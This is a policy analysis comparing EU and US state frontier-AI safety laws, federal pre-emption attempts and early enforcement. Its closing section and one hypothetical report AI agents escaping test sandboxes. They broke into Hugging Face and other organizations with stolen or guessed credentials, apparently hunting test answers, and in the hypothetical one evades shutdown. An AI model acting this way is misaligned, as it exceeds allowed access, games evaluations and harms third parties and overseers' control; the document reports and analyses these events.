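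The two sides mostly disagree about whether to compare the laws with S.B. 1047, which was stronger, or with the earlier voluntary promises, which were weaker. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* finds that much of S.B. 53 codifies what large companies already claimed to do. One exception is the duty to assess risks from models used only inside the company. In July 2025 no major developer published such assessments, and the signed law requires developers to send summaries of them to the state, but not to the public.

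The record supports the view that the bills had to be weakened for the governors to sign them. Both legislatures had already passed a release ban, and neither governor would sign one. But this evidence covers only two governors and explains only how the laws were enacted. Weakening the bills did not prevent federal opposition. Trump issued his order against state AI laws after California had enacted its weakened version and a week before Hochul signed New York's.

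It is much less clear that California had to give up audits. CSIS suggests that the final S.B. 53 had a "lock-in effect", leading other states to weaken their bills to match it, but Illinois kept a yearly audit in its bill and Governor Pritzker signed it. The Illinois duty begins in 2028, two years earlier than the one California dropped. Pritzker may have had an easier choice. He signed three months after Mythos had alarmed officials, and he had less to lose than Newsom, whose veto message said that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Illinois did not revive the release ban, the shutdown duty or S.B. 1047's liability provisions. But large developers that avoided an audit duty in California will have to hire an auditor to comply with Illinois law.

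## How far the European and American texts agree

American legislators cut their bills back to a set of duties that resembles the EU's in outline. The comparison by CSIS, which runs to June 2026, sets out how close the resemblance is. It covers nine texts:

- six state bills, namely California's S.B. 1047 and S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's S.B. 315, and the pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts;
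- the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice;
- the Seoul commitments that companies signed in 2024;
- a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators.

All nine texts require developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts removed), assess the dangers of their models, and take steps to reduce those dangers. All but Anthropic's proposal also require developers to protect their models from theft or tampering. CSIS finds that omission surprising.

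Counting nine texts overstates how far they agree. Companies wrote one and negotiated another, S.B. 1047 never became law, two bills are still pending, and New York and Illinois copied California. That leaves two separately worded sets of official rules, California's and the EU's.

California's law and the European rules both provide for safety frameworks, but they differ in what they require. California makes large developers publish their frameworks, while the EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to publish a summary at most. The AI Act directly requires developers to reduce systemic risks, whereas California requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. In Europe, only the Code calls for a framework, so Meta, which refused to sign it, has no explicit European duty to write one. California law would still require Meta to publish one if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

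### Differences of scope

CSIS finds four differences of scope: who has duties, which models the rules cover, which risks they address, and how much harm counts as catastrophic. The difference in who has duties matters least, because all the enacted rules fall mainly on developers. Illinois also sets requirements for auditors, and the EU places light duties on companies that retrain someone else's model. The table shows the other three differences, along with outside checks, deadlines and fines. Entries marked "Code" apply only to signatories.

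| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP, or by designation | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Yearly revenue | No minimum | Above $500 million for most duties | Above $500 million for most duties | Above $500 million for most duties |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and others the developer identifies (Code) | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | Same as California | Same as California |
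| Outside checks | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions (Code) | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Incident report | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days (Code) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The AI Act allows much larger fines than California does. Under Article 101, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while California caps fines at $1 million per violation.

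CSIS gets two details of the state laws wrong. It says S.B. 53 takes effect in January 2027, but Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both give January 1, 2026. It also says Illinois developers have 15 days to report most incidents, but the deadline is 72 hours, as the Illinois Senate Democrats' announcement *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms.

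The EU's lower compute threshold brings many more models under its rules. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed around 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and only three above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concludes that California's law would in practice cover only those three models and their two developers.

That conclusion is unreliable because all three models date from 2025, the list includes nothing from Anthropic or Google, and Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out after it. A list of outside estimates is better read as a minimum. Illinois may provide firmer information about the companies, though perhaps not about their models. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly directs the emergency agency to publish the names of large developers that file disclosure statements.

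The state threshold seems to exclude Europe's own developers for now. According to outside estimates, the French company Mistral had not reached it by July 2026 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

### One hospital attack under four sets of rules

Suppose that in 2027 a developer with $2 billion in revenue offers a model in the EU and all three states, and that the model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A criminal gets around the model's safeguards and uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's network and write code to exploit it. The criminal directs every step. The network is down for nine days, one patient dies because treatment comes too late, and the damage is $40 million. On Monday, March 1, the developer learns that its model was used in the attack. Assume that the hospital is in each of the four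 jurisdictions in turn.

In the EU, the developer has to decide whether this is a "serious incident". The Act's definition, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death, among other harms. One death is enough, and "indirectly" should cover a patient who died because treatment was delayed. The developer must report a serious incident to the AI Office.

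The deadlines in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) apply if the developer has signed it. For the death alone, the developer would have ten days to report, until March 11. But the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly covers cyberattacks, so the first report is due by March 6. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure would bring the deadline forward to March 3, but it is hard to call the disruption irreversible if the network works again after nine days. A developer that has not signed must report "without undue delay".

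The developer might object that its model worked as designed. The Act does not define "incident", and the European Commission (2025) described one in draft guidelines as an unplanned deviation in performance, which arguably excludes a model that follows a criminal's instructions. However, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the draft covers only high-risk AI systems, not the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models. The Code's drafters clearly had misuse in mind, because they asked for an account of any safeguards that users circumvented. They also tried to make reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

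None of the three states would require a report of the attack. Their laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the attack fits none of its four categories. Nobody stole or altered the model's weights, and the model did not deceive its developer. One death and $40 million in damage are far below the catastrophic thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even with 60 deaths, the attack would probably not count, because a human supervised it. The last category, loss of control that causes death or injury, has no minimum toll, but here the model did what its user wanted.

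Suppose instead that the user asked the model to test his own company's network, and the model attacked the hospital without being told to and evaded attempts to stop it. The single death would make this a critical safety incident in all three states. The developer would have until March 4 to notify New York's new office and Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general, and until March 16 to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. If other patients were still in imminent danger, the developer would also have to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

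Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's incident reporting rule applies to frontier developers regardless of revenue. The text of California's S.B. 53 has the same rule, although CSIS describes the law as covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

CSIS also writes that developers have longer to report in the EU than under most American bills. That is true of the second version of the attack, which would be reported to New York and Illinois two days before the EU. But the first version, which looks more like an ordinary cybercrime, would be reported only to the EU.

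Several smaller attacks could also escape the state definition. A 2026 comparison by Gomez and others, as summarized by Schwab and colleagues, found that California's two main concepts, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, have no direct counterpart in EU law. It also found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that individually fall below the threshold. If a criminal let a model attack 30 hospitals without supervision, and each attack caused one death and $40 million in damage, the total would be 30 deaths and $1.2 billion in damage. The state laws would treat this as a catastrophe if the attacks counted as a single incident. Otherwise, none of the attacks would be reportable.

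### Whether the EU exported its rules

One explanation for the resemblance is the "Brussels effect", law professor Anu Bradford's term for the EU's power to set standards outside its borders. Other governments may copy EU law, or companies may follow it everywhere because one standard is cheaper than several.

The most direct sign of copying is in an Illinois bill, separate from the one Pritzker signed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet that condition by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. At least one legislator therefore considered the European rules an acceptable substitute for a state's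 own, although he offered them to companies as a way to avoid lawsuits and did not propose adopting them as state law.

The timing and wording of the laws are evidence against copying. The bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024, S.B. 1047, already included a safety protocol, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection, almost a year before the EU published the Code. CSIS identifies Biden's 2023 order as the first influential document on frontier models, and reports that EU negotiators also used its compute threshold as a benchmark. Copying usually shows in the wording, as in New York's law, which took California's definitions almost word for word. California's law uses neither the EU's threshold nor its central terms, "systemic risk" and "serious incident".

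Other countries have not copied the EU's frontier rules either. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. None outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law.

Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, argues that the three state laws are moving American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. But most of his detailed comparison is between a draft federal bill and the Act's product-safety rules for high-risk systems, and he acknowledges that general-purpose AI does not fit that pattern.

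The other form of the Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules everywhere, is more plausible. Schwab and colleagues set out the arguments for and against it. Once companies had rebuilt their data systems to comply with the EU's privacy law, they had little reason to maintain a second, weaker system. The argument against a similar effect in AI is that companies can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe. The argument for it is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a different model for each market would cost too much.

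Both arguments are partly right, because some of the Code's duties have effects everywhere and others can be met in Europe alone. A developer that secures its weights against theft, or trains a model to refuse help with pathogens, does so for every customer. But it may choose to send incident reports only to the AI Office in Brussels. If it did, the AI Office would know what had happened after the first hospital attack, while officials in California might learn of it from the news.

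### Shared authors and a shared source

CSIS prefers a different explanation, that the same people and organizations influenced all the texts at about the same time. Yoshua Bengio supported S.B. 1047 and began chairing his EU drafting group shortly after Newsom vetoed it. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the expert report behind S.B. 53. Many of the same advocacy groups, some funded by the same donors, took part in both Europe and the US. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views in both places.

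CSIS has a reason to favour this account, because it wants Washington to build on the state laws and urges it not to regard them as imported European rules. But the lead author, Laura Caroli, advises a political group in the European Parliament, so one might have expected her to claim more credit for Europe.

It is well documented that some of the same experts took part in both the European and American processes, but this doesn't show that their recommendations were adopted. Bengio argued for outside evaluation in Europe, where the Code requires it with exceptions, while California dropped its audit requirement. Shared experts can explain the common outline of the rules, but not the disputed provisions, which depended more on local politics.

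Legislators in California and the Code's drafters in Europe were both turning an existing company practice into rules, with help from many of the same people. The findings in California's law, which the New York State Senate's text repeats almost exactly, state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. The legislators complained that not all developers disclosed enough. CSIS cites a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which found that companies' own frameworks largely matched the Code.

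California does not depend on the EU for its model, so the state laws would not lose their basis if the EU weakened its rules. But if the leading companies loosened their frameworks together, both the EU and state rules could weaken at once.

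## Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could override all three state frontier AI laws with a single statute, but it has no such power over the EU's rules. Since mid-2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to override state AI laws. By early December 2026, they had weakened one state's law on discrimination by AI but had not overridden any of the frontier laws.

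### The 2025 moratorium

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in that summer's budget bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed the moratorium, which offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to negotiate a five-year version with Cruz. When that failed, she joined another Republican and two Democrats in proposing to strike the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

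The Senate voted 99 to 1 for their amendment on July 1, 2025. It then passed the budget bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and the House passed the bill two days later, 218 to 214, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

Opposition to pre-emption was weaker than the 99–1 vote suggests. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, so Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision, presumably because he knew it had lost. Republican leaders also had strong reason to drop a provision that divided their party, since the bill passed by one vote. No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law, so the senators weren't defending one. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, spoke of state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles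 in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

House Republican leaders considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill late in 2025, but that failed too.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump then turned to his own powers. The order he signed on December 11, 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and sets out what federal agencies should do until Congress passes one:

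- The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.
- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. The list must include laws that make AI models alter truthful answers, and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- States with laws on the list lose some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies consider whether they can refuse grants to a state with such a law unless it promises not to enforce the law while it receives the money.
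- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

The order names only one state law, a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. But California's S.B. 53 consists mostly of disclosure duties, so the second and fourth steps could easily apply to it. A state that accepted the grant condition would keep its law on the books but stop enforcing it.

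### Why an order can't override state law

The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. It does not give the same status to a president's policy, so Trump can order the Justice Department to sue California but cannot order California's attorney general to stop enforcing S.B. 53. Evidently for this reason, the order also directs two presidential advisers to write a pre-emption law for Congress to consider.

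Federal agencies can override state law by regulation only where Congress has given them authority over the subject. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and it would have to persuade a court that its authority covers safety reports about AI models. An FTC policy statement is weaker because it explains how the agency interprets a statute and does not itself bind anyone. The grant conditions also need a basis in the laws that created the grants.

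The remaining option is to challenge the state laws in court. The order suggests two grounds for a lawsuit, interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations, and the Commerce Department's instructions suggest a third, free speech.

A state law conflicts with federal law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A claim of conflict is weak against the frontier laws because Congress has passed no statute on frontier safety. The June 2026 order on testing models offers little support for such a claim because it expressly creates no mandatory requirements. A challenger might instead argue that frontier AI is a matter of national security and therefore for the federal government alone. California can answer that its law lets developers redact information where national security requires it, and excludes lawful federal activity from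 its definition of catastrophic risk.

The commerce argument relies on the rule that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or impose burdens on interstate trade that far outweigh the benefits to its own residents. The frontier laws treat local and outside developers alike, and California's falls heavily on its own companies. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that made out-of-state farmers change how they kept pigs if they wanted to sell pork in the state. The Court declined to strike down a law merely because it changed conduct elsewhere. A developer based outside California would have a better case against having to report on a model that it used only internally and never offered to Californians.

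The free speech argument is the most serious because it challenges the disclosure requirements themselves. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that having to publish a safety framework forces it to state opinions about which risks are catastrophic. The state would reply that courts allow it to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product, and that the results of testing a model for biological weapons risks fit that description better than a definition of hate speech does. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* (2026) lists *xAI v. Bonta*, in which a California AI transparency law survived a challenge from Elon Musk's company. Even if a court struck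 down the duty to publish a framework, the whistleblower protections could survive.

### The Justice Department's two cases

The department is known to have intervened in two lawsuits over state AI laws, both filed by xAI. The first challenged the Colorado law that Trump had named. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026), the law would have imposed disclosure and risk-reduction duties on developers of AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and health care. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression.

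The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, separately alleging that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between races and sexes while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. The argument would not work against S.B. 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex.

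Colorado backed down in stages. Its attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. State legislators then turned to a compromise bill. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) says the bill removed the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moved the starting date from June 2026 to January 2027. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that the state had already repealed the original law by July, when a new federal proposal against ideology in state AI laws singled out Colorado again.

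Colorado is the clearest case of a state narrowing an AI law under federal pressure, and it dropped the kinds of duties that the frontier laws rely on. The federal intervention probably wasn't the only cause, because efforts to amend and delay the law were already under way when xAI sued, according to Proskauer.

Minnesota did not give up its ban on "nudification" technology, which creates fake intimate images of real people. Both chambers had passed the ban almost unanimously. xAI sued on July 29, three days before it took effect, and a judge refused to block the ban, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without becoming a party. The department cited the December order and argued that the state defines intimate body parts more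 broadly than federal law does, so the ban would cover an artificial picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned that excessive state measures could harm national security, an argument it could reuse against a frontier AI law. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the court to dismiss xAI's case.

No one appears to have challenged the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois in court. The federal government may think its legal case is too weak, or may care more about laws it considers ideological. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not immediately respond when asked whether the Colorado case was part of the work that Trump had ordered. Developers have little reason to sue over such inexpensive duties, and two of the three laws don't start to apply until January 2027. The absence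 of lawsuits so far is therefore weak evidence that the laws would survive one.

In November 2026 the Justice Department set up another AI task force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). It will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI rather than sue states.

### Pre-emption with federal rules attached

In 2026 proposals to pre-empt state laws began to include federal rules, which the moratorium had lacked. The White House issued its National AI Legislative Framework in March, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* notes. Trump had asked his advisers for a pre-emption law that would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI, but he did not list frontier safety among the exceptions.

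Blackburn also released a draft that month. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the draft would have limited state regulation of AI development while preserving some consumer protection powers. She had led the campaign to remove the moratorium eight months earlier, so her draft is the best evidence that the 99–1 vote did not reject pre-emption in principle.

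The most important proposal came on June 4 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. For three years, their Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks much like those California requires, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

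Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, but Roll Call found no distinction in the text between federalizing a law and pre-empting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could override all three. State attorneys general would have kept a role in enforcing the federal version.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, thought it contained the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but that its pre-emption was so broad that it would do more harm than good. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he urged legislators to fix the draft rather than abandon it.

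### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), on July 23. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they handle catastrophic risks, having outsiders audit or verify that work, and reporting incidents. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws that don't target AI developers.

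The word "new" is ambiguous. It might mean obligations that a state adopts after the federal law, in which case S.B. 53 would survive. But the clause also stops states from enforcing such obligations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. So the sponsors seem to have meant any obligation beyond those in the federal act. California's whistleblower protections are probably safe, because they don't fall clearly into any of the three areas.

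The sponsors had narrowed the subject matter, but they had also removed the three-year limit, so the new pre-emption had no expiry date. In exchange, the federal duties would have been stronger than the states' in several ways:

- A developer would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control over the model, even if nobody was hurt. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which California said fell below its reporting threshold, would probably have qualified.
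- A company would count as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover some laboratories that have spent heavily but sell too little for the state laws to treat them as large.
- The very largest developers would need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate, meaning good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The Illinois audit checks only whether a company has kept its own promises.
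- The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Officials could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, which would rule out another improvised use of export controls.

In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". He still expected it to be hard to pass. The collection also quotes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a research group on AI auditing, which wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gave officials 180 days to write the main regulations, so without such a delay, neither set of rules might have been fully in place for a time.

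The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### One national rule or many

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argue that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". This is plainly true of a stolen model or a cyberattack, and a federal regulator could use classified intelligence that a state disaster agency doesn't have. A federal law would also protect people in the 47 states without a frontier AI law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, adds the familiar complaint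 about a patchwork of 50 state rules.

The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier laws than for AI law in general, because the three laws are very similar and mostly spare start-ups, which are a concern in the December order. The argument would be stronger if, for example, ten states each required a different kind of audit.

Opponents mostly object to losing the state laws, not to having a federal one. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current minimum into a federal maximum, leaving states unable to respond to new dangers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The moratorium clearly failed that test, while the FRONTIER Act came much closer to meeting it.

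Relying on one regulator is also risky, because if the responsible official at the Commerce Department lost interest in frontier safety, no state could fill the gap with its own requirements. The FRONTIER Act reduced this risk by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority over theirs.

A federal law could avoid most of the dispute by setting a minimum that states may exceed. Developers would still face some differences between states, but every American would have basic protection. Many state officials want Congress to act, and in September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked it for a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

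### How much the failures prove

| Date | Measure | State laws at risk | Federal rules offered | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | AI regulation in general, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Any that the administration considers onerous | A possible disclosure standard | Two known court interventions, neither over a frontier law |
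| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Laws on AI development, for three years | Safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day | Sponsors reworked the frontier parts |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Frontier disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no time limit | Stronger duties and emergency orders | Not enacted; Trahan has revised it |

The failure of these federal attempts is good evidence that the states' frontier AI laws remain law, and that California's is still in force. The attempts also show that supporters of pre-emption had to concede more to win political support. In a year, they went from offering no federal safety rules to offering some that were stricter than the states' own.

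Congress has never voted on the state laws, so its failure to override them doesn't show that it approves of them. Past failures also don't make success unlikely next time, because supporters of pre-emption need to win only once, perhaps with a clause in a large bill that members feel unable to reject. Colorado changed its law without Congress passing anything. Other states may have dropped or softened bills because they expected a lawsuit or feared losing grants, which a list of failed federal measures would not show.

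### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their victory makes a bare moratorium very unlikely for the next two years. Trump can still veto their bills, however, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses.

Three proposals were under consideration by December 4, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in Transformer. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, with no binding federal safety standards.

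None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Leaving out pre-emption may have reduced Republican support. Obernolte, who co-sponsored the July version of the FRONTIER Act, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. Three Republicans sponsored the version with pre-emption. Of the December proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has any Republican support. Legislators may yet restore some pre-emption to win the votes they need.

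A year after Trump's order condemned "cumbersome regulation", a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois will require an audit.

Even if Congress passed a federal law quickly, the states would still do much of the regulating for some time. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, six months after the Illinois audit requirement takes effect.

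## How the rules have been enforced so far

The European Commission had announced no fine under its rules for general-purpose models by early December 2026. Its AI Office had got as far as demanding information from developers. California, the only state whose frontier law was in force, had sued OpenAI over unsafe testing, but it was relying mainly on older laws and had yet to win a judgment. The main public steps in 2026 were:

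| Date | Authority | Step | Type of law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 24 | AI Office | Formal questions to more than 30 companies | AI Act |
| September 30 | California attorney general | Subpoena to OpenAI | State investigation |
| October | AI Office | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents | AI Act |
| October 14 | Federal Trade Commission | Demands for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Consumer protection |
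| November 16 | California attorney general | Lawsuit against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance |

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The EU could have postponed enforcement against frontier developers when it amended the AI Act, but it delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems instead. The Commission proposed the amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. The high-risk rules cover systems such as software that employers use to screen job applicants, and were due to apply in August 2026. They now start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. From December 2, 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

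The amendments did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which began on August 2, 2026 as planned. This is fairly good evidence of political support for the frontier rules, because legislators were already delaying other parts of the Act. There was also a practical reason for the different treatment, since the high-risk rules depended on technical standards that were not ready, whereas frontier developers already had the Code of Practice.

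The package added to the AI Office's work. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the proposal made the office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of systems built into very large online platforms.

### What the AI Office can do

The Act gives the office three main powers over developers of general-purpose models, which it can use in order of severity:

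1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information, including technical documentation and model reports.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

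Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines itself, which avoids the delays seen in enforcing EU privacy law, where each country's regulator handles its own cases.

If a developer does not answer a request from the Commission, the Commission can issue a second one, and the developer risks a fine for not answering only after that, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

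The office also lacks some ordinary investigative powers. The law firm Orrick (2024) points out that the Act does not directly empower the Commission to interview people, take statements or carry out inspections, except when it acts as a market surveillance authority. Two other EU technology laws do give it such powers. The omission matters most when something goes wrong inside a company. Officials can learn what a model can do by evaluating it, but to find out what happened during a test in July, they need the company's logs and accounts from the people who were watching.

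### The agents that escaped

Several companies had safety incidents in 2026. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its AI agents, models that use software tools with little human direction, had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California later alleged in a lawsuit that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to the test.

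The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems. In September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies, partly by guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise.

Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes an earlier case that became public later, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act required. This acknowledgement is the closest thing in the public record to an official finding that a frontier developer broke the EU rules. The incident happened before the Commission could fine anyone.

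Nobody has a reliable total of AI loss-of-control incidents. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counted more than 300 incidents in July and 1,600 over the year, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. It is hard to tell from these figures how many models broke out of a secure test or did any damage.

### The first requests for information

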